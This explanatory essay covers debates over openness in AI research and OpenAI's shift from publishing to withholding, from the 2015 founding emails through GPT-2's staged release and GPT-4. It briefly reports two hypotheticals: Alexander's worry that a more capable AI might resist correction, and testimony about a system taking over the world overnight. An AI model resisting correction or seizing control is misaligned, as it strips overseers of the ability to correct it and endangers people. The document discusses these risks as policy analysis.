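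Bostrom also gave a simple model of why openness can help a small group that needs to add only one last idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI needs three key ideas and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in the time available. If nobody publishes, the researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding them all, about 276 times the lone researcher's chance. If everybody publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to find it. When hardware is scarce, openness instead helps whoever already owns the most computers, such as governments and large companies.

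His advice differs by what a lab might disclose:

- **Science and code.** A lab could publish while advanced AI is distant and stop as it gets closer. But closing later may be harder than opening later, in which case a lab that starts out open gives up an option.
- **Safety techniques.** Labs should share these, as long as they do not reveal too much else.
- **Capabilities.** Openness helps society to prepare and makes it easier for a government to take control of a project. It may also intensify the race, and here Bostrom cited the 2013 model.
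- **Goals.** Openness is generally welcome. Rivals who expect to benefit from a lab's success have less reason to rush, which in the race model means lower enmity.

Most of this advice depends on timelines, meaning how near advanced AI is. Takeoff speed matters mainly for decisions about sharing science and code, and it gives a lab no obvious reason to hide its goals or safety techniques.

### When do defenders gain more than attackers?

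Bostrom was mostly concerned with who builds advanced AI and how carefully. Published research can also help people who want to misuse AI, and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain most from a paper when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the discovery but not enough to make it themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, a fix exists, and they can spread it easily.

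Disclosure often works well for software flaws because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates install it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Disclosure works even less well for uranium enrichment, since the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

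Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

They did not discuss takeoff, and they set aside accidents by careless developers, which are a central worry for people who expect a fast takeoff. Their argument is still relevant to takeoff because defence takes time. A patch that takes three weeks to write is useful if the next big advance in attack is a year away, and much less useful if it is a month away. New habits, such as confirming a caller's identity by other means, can take years to spread and would come too late in a fast takeoff. AI could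 offset some of this delay by writing patches faster, although that would help more with software than with locks or habits.

### Whom does withholding weights delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a lab deciding whether to release a finished model's weights. Withholding them delays only people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. Others may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's output, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model.

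The main variables are the rates at which sophisticated adversaries (λS) and ordinary defenders (λD) find an adequate substitute. Withholding gives adversaries the advantage in access exactly when λS is greater than λD. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so the average waits (1/λS and 1/λD) are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both chances to 100%, which is a larger gain for defenders.

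That alone does not justify release. Commey also counts misuse by opportunists who would never have found a substitute, the protection that many independent defenders can provide, the wider benefits of access, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall a release. In a simplified version of the model, public release is better than controlled access once λS passes a threshold. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough, no such threshold exists, and controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

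Commey tested four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32.3% with a wider one.

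Early access helps only if defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate *m* and the period of early access lasts *t* years, the chance of this is

*m*/(*m* + λS) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + λS)*t*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At the baseline rates, with *m* = 2.5, a one-year period succeeds 70% of the time. If adversaries found substitutes ten times as fast, the figure would fall to 21%. If defenders also worked ten times as fast, it would return to 72%. What matters is whether defence speeds up along with everything else.

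Commey did not discuss takeoff either. In Commey's model, the rates stay constant, the lab has a single finished AI system, and no AI helps to build its successor. If a fast takeoff meant only that adversaries found substitutes sooner, the results would reverse the rule in this section's heading. Controlled access came out best in 25.3% of the combinations in the slowest quarter of adversary rates and in 12.9% of those in the fastest quarter.

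But a fast takeoff could also make substitutes harder to find, because other models would fall further behind the leader's newest one. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would leave open models with between 1/16 and 1/128 of the leader's capability. Someone who thinks that releasing a model could itself set off a takeoff would also enter a very large irreversible cost, and would then favour withholding at any rate of substitution. The theoretical model takes the size of that cost as given.

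### What reverses the rule?

The rule is most plausible for the methods, code and weights of a developer with a moderate lead. If safety work takes Bostrom's six months and publishing would cut the lead by four months, a developer 12 months ahead can publish and still finish the work in time. A developer three months ahead cannot finish in time even if it publishes nothing, and might do better to seek outside help with safety. Secrecy determines whether the work is finished in time only when the lead is between six and ten months. A faster takeoff makes it worse to be overtaken, but does not by itself change those limits.

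The case for secrecy also depends on whether a lab can keep its secrets. If a rival can steal a model's weights as soon as training ends, withholding them from the public mostly affects people who wouldn't steal them, including outside safety researchers and defenders. A lab that expects a fast takeoff but cannot protect its weights would lose outside help by withholding them, without keeping its lead.

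The number of rivals matters too. A lab with one or two distant competitors can delay them by staying silent, while a lab with dozens of close competitors probably cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes can have been close to the leaders. The paper also argues that racing is likely to make developers more secretive. A secretive lab may therefore be responding to its competitors, whatever it believes about takeoff.

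A slow takeoff does not automatically favour openness either. It gives defenders more time, but some misuse has no good defence, and nobody can recall published weights once a danger becomes clear.

The rule can reverse if the leader can't be trusted. If the leader would use its advantage to seize power or race further ahead, a fast takeoff is a reason to open up its work, because nobody could correct the leader afterwards. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check how careful the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that teams that keep their knowledge secret may also find it harder to build the trust they would need for an agreement with each other.

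## Why did OpenAI begin open when its founders expected to close?

OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, the company most likely to lead. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from court records and company posts.

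Altman sent Musk a fuller plan that June. The new laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world, a board of five would decide. They would also have an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep private. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

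On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed a firmer rule in an email. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' contracts would mention the requirement. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk's reply discussed the legal structure and Y Combinator's role, but not the release rule.

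The founders had therefore discussed withholding some of their work before they announced anything. Altman did not mention takeoff in any of these emails.

### The public case in December 2015

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In the announcement, the founders wrote that they wanted the benefits of AI to be distributed as widely and evenly as possible. They said they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents.

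Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and "we think probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, but said it would be open source and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", not just to Google.

Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would probably restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else was the greater danger, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor gained control of it.

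This defence works better for a slow takeoff than a fast one. Altman also promised more openness than he had planned. He had proposed that the board should be able to block a release, but three weeks later he told Levy that everything would be available.

### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, Alexander replied to the founders in the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which begins with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In 1920, a group of rich and powerful people fear that one nation will monopolize nuclear weapons. Their physicists find a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but a small mistake in building it will destroy half the world. The group sends the instructions to every household. This ends the danger of monopoly, but within a week somebody makes the mistake and destroys half the world.

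Alexander thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because many people would then have similar systems and could adjust them until they worked well. If AI improved very suddenly and was hard to control, he thought open publication would let a careless developer, like his hypothetical Dr. Amoral, determine how fast everyone moved.

He gave two reasons to expect a hard takeoff. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so most of the differences in intelligence that matter in practice may lie within a narrow range. He also suspected that once researchers had the basic principles, perhaps enough for an AI as smart as a cow, they could reach and then pass human level mainly by simulating more neurons.

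Controlling the AI was a separate problem. If Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff, Google can correct the program. An AI that became more capable than its makers might resist correction, so they would have to test it thoroughly while it was still weak. Publishing it early would take away the time for those tests.

Alexander then questioned whether monopoly was dangerous enough to justify this risk. He argued that the government could regulate or break up a company that gained power slowly. If AI made a company stronger than the government before anyone could respond, that would be a fast takeoff, and giving Dr. Evil the research would then be foolish even if the AI stayed obedient.

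This argument leaves out a takeoff of a few years, which could be too fast for courts and legislatures but slow enough for other developers to keep up with the leader. Openness might do some good in that case. The argument also assumes that the government would want to stop the company rather than join it. His guess about neurons was partly right, since developers have made AI far more capable by training larger networks. But this took years and many billions of dollars, so a copy of the published principles would not have been enough for a careless person to do the same.

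Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed one the month before. Alexander also wondered whether the project was an act of desperation by careful people who were losing a race and gave their work away to win help from academics and open-source programmers.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Two weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent the essay to Musk. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

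Musk forwarded the message to Altman, OpenAI's research head Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer Greg Brockman. Sutskever replied within an hour. He wrote that the essay was about a hard takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, he said, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off.

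He did not dispute any of this. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after the exchange began.

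The sender's name was blacked out when these emails became public in 2024, but Hassabis's name appears in an exhibit from the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis was competing with OpenAI for researchers. Musk said he and Hassabis had both tried to recruit Sutskever, and called it one of the toughest recruiting battles of his life (Fortune, 2023). On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff. Hassabis therefore stood to gain if OpenAI became less attractive to researchers, and his own laboratory would restrict its publications years later. That does not make his objection wrong, and Sutskever accepted it.

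Sutskever summarized what would follow from a hard takeoff without saying how likely one was, so his answer does not show that he expected one. He also tied the change in policy to how close AI was, which is a matter of timelines rather than takeoff speed. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2017.

The policy of starting open and closing later fits a hard takeoff badly, even though a hard takeoff was the danger under discussion. For it to work, OpenAI would have to recognize that AI was close before it had published enough for a careless team to finish building it. In Alexander's example, the AI is only as smart as a cow a month before it transforms the solar system. A laboratory that took that possibility seriously would have reason to withhold its best ideas from the beginning.

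Sutskever had a partial defence of OpenAI's early openness. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas about how a system could learn without labelled examples, apply old knowledge to new tasks and keep learning over its lifetime. If those discoveries were years away, OpenAI's early papers were unlikely to be dangerous. But OpenAI aimed to make those discoveries itself, so its most successful work would be the most dangerous to publish.

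### A plan to close, or a way to recruit?

Statements by Musk and Brockman, as well as Sutskever's email, support the view that openness was a recruitment policy. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had told him in November that the announcement mainly had to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

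OpenAI needed to offer recruits something besides money. In February 2016 its standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, or stock of equal value. Brockman was trying to hire someone who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. That month Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas come from top people, and that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less. If OpenAI most needed talented researchers, and researchers like to publish, openness was a valuable way to recruit them.

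The founders were motivated by fear of concentrated power as well as by recruitment. Altman had written privately about distributing power before OpenAI had anyone to recruit. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he believed its philosophy was one mind to rule the world. Brockman and Sutskever raised a similar concern in September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a proposed for-profit company. They told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator.

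The founders wanted a rival to Google because they feared that AI would have a single owner. That fear doesn't explain why the rival had to publish its science, since a laboratory can also spread power by giving people access to its finished systems, which Sutskever's definition of "Open" allowed.

| Date | Who was speaking, and to whom | Position on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | Keep discussing what to open-source |
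| November 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | The board must approve the release of dangerous technology |
| December 2015 | Altman to an interviewer | Everything will be available to everyone |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to the other founders, privately | Share everything for now, and less as AI gets closer |
| March 2016 | Brockman, in a draft answer for the magazine *Wired* | Give research away for now, and perhaps delay sharing dangerous technology |
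| April 2018 | OpenAI, in its public Charter | Publish most research now, and expect to publish less |

Brockman's draft answers to a *Wired* fact checker suggest that the founders were not trying to hide that OpenAI might close. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Brockman checked the answers with Musk, who replied, "Sounds good".

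Brockman left out the recruitment reason, and he wrote only that sharing *might* not be best, whereas Sutskever had written that becoming less open *will* make sense. A researcher who joined OpenAI in December 2015 because of Altman's interview would have expected more openness than the founders did.

The founders seem to have expected from mid-2015 that they would withhold some work, but they did not yet have a plan for it. The released emails from 2015 and 2016 contain no date for the change, no level of capability that would trigger it and no list of what to withhold. Hard takeoff comes up in them only after Hassabis raised it. Recruitment best explains why OpenAI started by sharing its science, and a general fear of dangerous technology explains why the founders kept the right to stop sharing it.

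### Other reasons to close

By 2017 Sutskever considered computing power much more important than he had a year earlier. That July he told Musk and Brockman that hardware for training neural networks would probably become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected OpenAI to find that algorithm within another two to four years.

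This was a belief that AGI might arrive suddenly, though he did not say how fast AI would improve afterwards. It makes his policy of closing gradually look riskier, because a laboratory may get little warning that AGI is close. Yet he did not recommend publishing less. He wanted more researchers, a larger cluster and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", all of which would take a lot of money.

Nine days later Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and said this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown date. Musk's concern about China was a reason to guard research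 whether takeoff was fast or slow.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, made a commercial argument against openness. He told Musk in an email that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". Bostrom had made a similar point about openness when hardware is scarce, and neither argument depends on how fast takeoff will be.

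Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. KTVU's *Live updates* reported testimony from the 2026 trial that he told the staff he would build AGI at Tesla, and that some of them thought it reckless to race. Josh Achiam, who challenged him at the meeting, testified that they did not know whether a sudden takeoff was science fiction. He described a system that is left running overnight and can take over the world by morning.

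Brockman testified that Musk had planned to do the Tesla work in secret because shareholders would not like it. If so, Musk was willing to abandon openness for a reason unrelated to safety. Both witnesses were recalling events from eight years earlier and had stakes in OpenAI, Achiam's worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion.

### The 2018 Charter

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles. Musk answered, "Sounds fine", and OpenAI published the Charter a week later. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

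This sentence is close to what Sutskever had written two years earlier, but it does not mention a hard takeoff or recruitment. It also resembles Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques while being more careful with other research. But the Charter did not define the concerns that would lead OpenAI to publish less, so readers could not tell which results it would withhold, or when. "Security" could cover theft by a foreign government, misuse by criminals or an AI that its makers could not control. OpenAI cited the sentence ten months after publishing the Charter, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

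In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. This assumes that people would see AGI coming about two years ahead, which fits poorly with Sutskever's overnight experiment.

On 23 April, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that its program for playing the video game Dota 2 had improved sharply. Some people at OpenAI now worried that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

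OpenAI also changed how it described itself to the tax authorities. In its filing for 2016, it wrote that it was building AI as part of a larger community and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2017 filing had the same wording, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) compared the filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that OpenAI had removed the sentence from the 2018 one.

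### What *Musk v. Altman* added

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the organization's charitable purpose. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

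OpenAI had already used the January 2016 emails in its defence. Its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quoted Sutskever on becoming less open, followed by Musk's "Yup", as evidence that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the main text stops just before the words about recruitment, so readers saw a safety policy that Musk had accepted but not that openness had been useful to OpenAI in the meantime.

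In court, Musk and OpenAI disagreed about what "open" had meant. Musk testified that it stood for open source (Robertson, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt later questioned Musk about the "Yup" email and the email about an ongoing conversation. When he also asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok, Musk said, "No, but it will" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

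The emails support Savitt on the narrow point, because they show that Musk had agreed in private, more than once, that OpenAI might not share everything. But OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and Altman had publicly promised much more. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that the founders had failed to open-source their technology as the founding document required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

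Some of the testimony is hard to interpret. KTVU reported that Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. Yet OpenAI released Gym, a free set of tools for training and comparing AI programs, in April 2016. Brockman may have meant something narrower, or the live report may have omitted part of the exchange.

OpenAI later removed the open-source wording from its certificate. According to KTVU's paraphrase, its lawyers told the jury in closing that OpenAI had stopped being open source to avoid speeding up its competitors. A careful developer could have done this to protect its lead before a fast takeoff, but an ordinary company could have done it to protect its business. The trial could not help settle which explanation was right, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the lawyers could not discuss catastrophe or extinction.

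On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the founders had broken a promise to be open.

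## Did fear of a sudden jump hold back GPT-2 and GPT-4?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Six years later the company linked this caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden step. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, said that belief had nothing to do with the caution.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue almost any opening passage for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

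In its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". People might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but not the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset.

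The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew some other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss when to publish, as biologists and computer security experts had long done. It promised to say more about its strategy in six months.

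In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI had at first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

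Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would build something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. It also gave the two largest versions to selected partners who worked on AI and security. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

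OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small gain of 0.19 from the last doubling in size made it more inclined to release the full model.

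Detecting GPT-2's text was harder. OpenAI built a program that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 1% of 10,000 online posts come from GPT-2, and the program also wrongly flags 5% of the genuine posts. It would catch 95 of the 100 GPT-2 posts but also flag 495 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would come from GPT-2. OpenAI recommended combining such programs with human judgment and information about where a text came from.

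A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism or anarchism. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The absence of misuse is some evidence that the delay was unnecessary, since the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full model and anyone could have used it from August. It is not proof, because the full model was not public during those nine months. By November other groups had released larger language models, so withholding the full model no longer protected much. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

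### Did OpenAI mention takeoff in 2019?

OpenAI did not mention takeoff, self-improving AI or a sudden arrival of AGI in the February announcement, the May update or the November post. It came closest when it quoted the Charter's sentence about safety and security concerns. It said GPT-2 might be the "early beginnings" of those concerns, which it expected might grow over time.

That suggests gradual change, and so does OpenAI's description of the model. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT. It had more than ten times the parameters and was trained on more than ten times the data. OpenAI expected further gains from more data and computing power.

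GPT-2 was nonetheless a big step on some tests. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, it cut the record for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 99 to 8.6. People score about 1 or 2. The gain was smaller on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where GPT-2 raised the record from 63.7% to 70.7%, while people score above 92%. An unexpected improvement in writing could be a good reason to worry about fake news, even for someone who expected AGI to arrive gradually.

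### The explanation of March 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later wrote that it used to view the development of AGI as a "discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

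Strictly, the fear of a sudden jump is a belief about discontinuity, not takeoff speed. But like the expectation of a fast takeoff, it gives developers reason to be careful early, because they may not get a clear warning.

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, later led its policy research, and co-wrote the February 2019 announcement with six others. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his social media comments on the GPT-2 decision. He asked what part of it had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it". He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with its current policy of iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

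He also challenged the word "disproportionate". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he conceded that publishing GPT-2 immediately would probably have been fine in hindsight, but he didn't think it would have been responsible given what OpenAI knew at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight".

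OpenAI seems to have softened the passage soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the company called its caution "disproportionate" and said that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The later version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release" instead. The addition of "initially" matters more, because the earlier version left out that OpenAI had released the whole model within nine months.

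### Which account fits the 2019 documents?

Brundage is right about the reasons OpenAI gave. OpenAI's stated reason in 2019 was fear of misuse, and it repeated that reason in the sentence describing its old approach to GPT-2.

He overstated how gradual the plan was at first. In February OpenAI said that it was releasing a small model instead of the full trained one, and promised only to discuss the matter again. It did not give a series of sizes or a date for the full version. OpenAI moved to staged release in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the release, also used GPT-2 as an example of staged release when she looked back on all nine months in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

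GPT-2 also differed from OpenAI's later products in that OpenAI could not withdraw it after release, because it had published the weights of each version. If criminals had started using the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI could have cancelled the next release but not recalled that one. Mowshowitz nevertheless wrote that GPT-2 had served the purpose of iterative deployment, which he described as finding out what a model does while its developer can still turn it off.

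OpenAI's account has some support, because the company did treat GPT-2 partly as practice. In February it hoped the experiment would be a case study for other researchers, and in November it hoped to help "developers of future powerful models". But practice is useful whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually. It may be more useful if progress is gradual, since lessons from one model are then more likely to apply to the next.

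Some people at OpenAI probably did expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Sutskever, who had written in 2017 about a chance of "waking up to AGI", co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote it, said in a 2024 retrospective quoted by Willison that using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present was a big problem. His comment is consistent with the company having thought about later models as well as GPT-2, but a future risk need not be sudden. OpenAI may have described its former beliefs accurately and still have been wrong about why it withheld GPT-2.

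Both sides had something to gain from their version of events. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make. OpenAI was selling AI products by 2025, and its account made caution about releasing them look like the result of an outdated theory. Brundage feared that the company was setting a burden of proof that would require critics to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would delay a release. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible justifications for departing from its earlier safety standards in the future.

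In 2019 some critics asked whether OpenAI was staging a publicity stunt, because it let selected journalists try GPT-2 while withholding it from other researchers. The announcement did end with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI may well have wanted the attention, but it did not need nine months of work on detection and misuse to get it, so fear of misuse explains that work better.

### GPT-4

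OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's test results, including a score around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI also published a long account of the model's risks. But it withheld further details of the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power used in training, the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

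| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Source and amount published, dataset withheld | General types of source published, everything else withheld |
| Training method | Described in a paper | Described in outline only |
| Use of the full model | Selected journalists, and later research partners | Customers |
| Weights of the full model | Withheld for nine months | Withheld |

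OpenAI explained how it built GPT-2 but stopped most people from using it. When it let customers use GPT-4, it did not explain how it had built the model. Restricting access to GPT-2 fits a fear of misuse, because the people OpenAI worried about needed a working model more than a paper. Withholding GPT-4's method fits a fear of competitors, who could learn more from the method than from using the model. It could also fit a fear of careless developers, who would need the method to build a similar system.

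In its account of GPT-4's risks, OpenAI described a related concern that releasing advanced models could encourage a race, lower safety standards and shorten timelines. This was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good records. They predicted that another six-month delay and less publicity would reduce the danger, but OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra delay.

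OpenAI also thought AI might plausibly speed up technological development, "especially the development of better AI systems", which is close to recursive self-improvement. It could have argued that publishing GPT-4's design would help rivals catch up and accelerate this process, but it did not give that reason for withholding the design. Its concern about racing was mainly about safety standards and timelines, and would apply to a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

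Other parts of the report fit poorly with a fear that the next model would be a complete surprise. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, with the formula

L(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. It estimated these from much smaller models trained in a similar way, and the forecast was very accurate. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. These forecasts do not rule out a dangerous surprise, because a model's loss does not reveal everything it can do. OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task where larger models had tended to do worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

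### "We were wrong"

Sutskever's explanation appeared the day after the launch in James Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He put competition first. GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change, because at some point it would be quite easy for someone to cause a great deal of harm with such models.

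When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if AGI was going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent", and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. Less than two years later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, as VICE reported.

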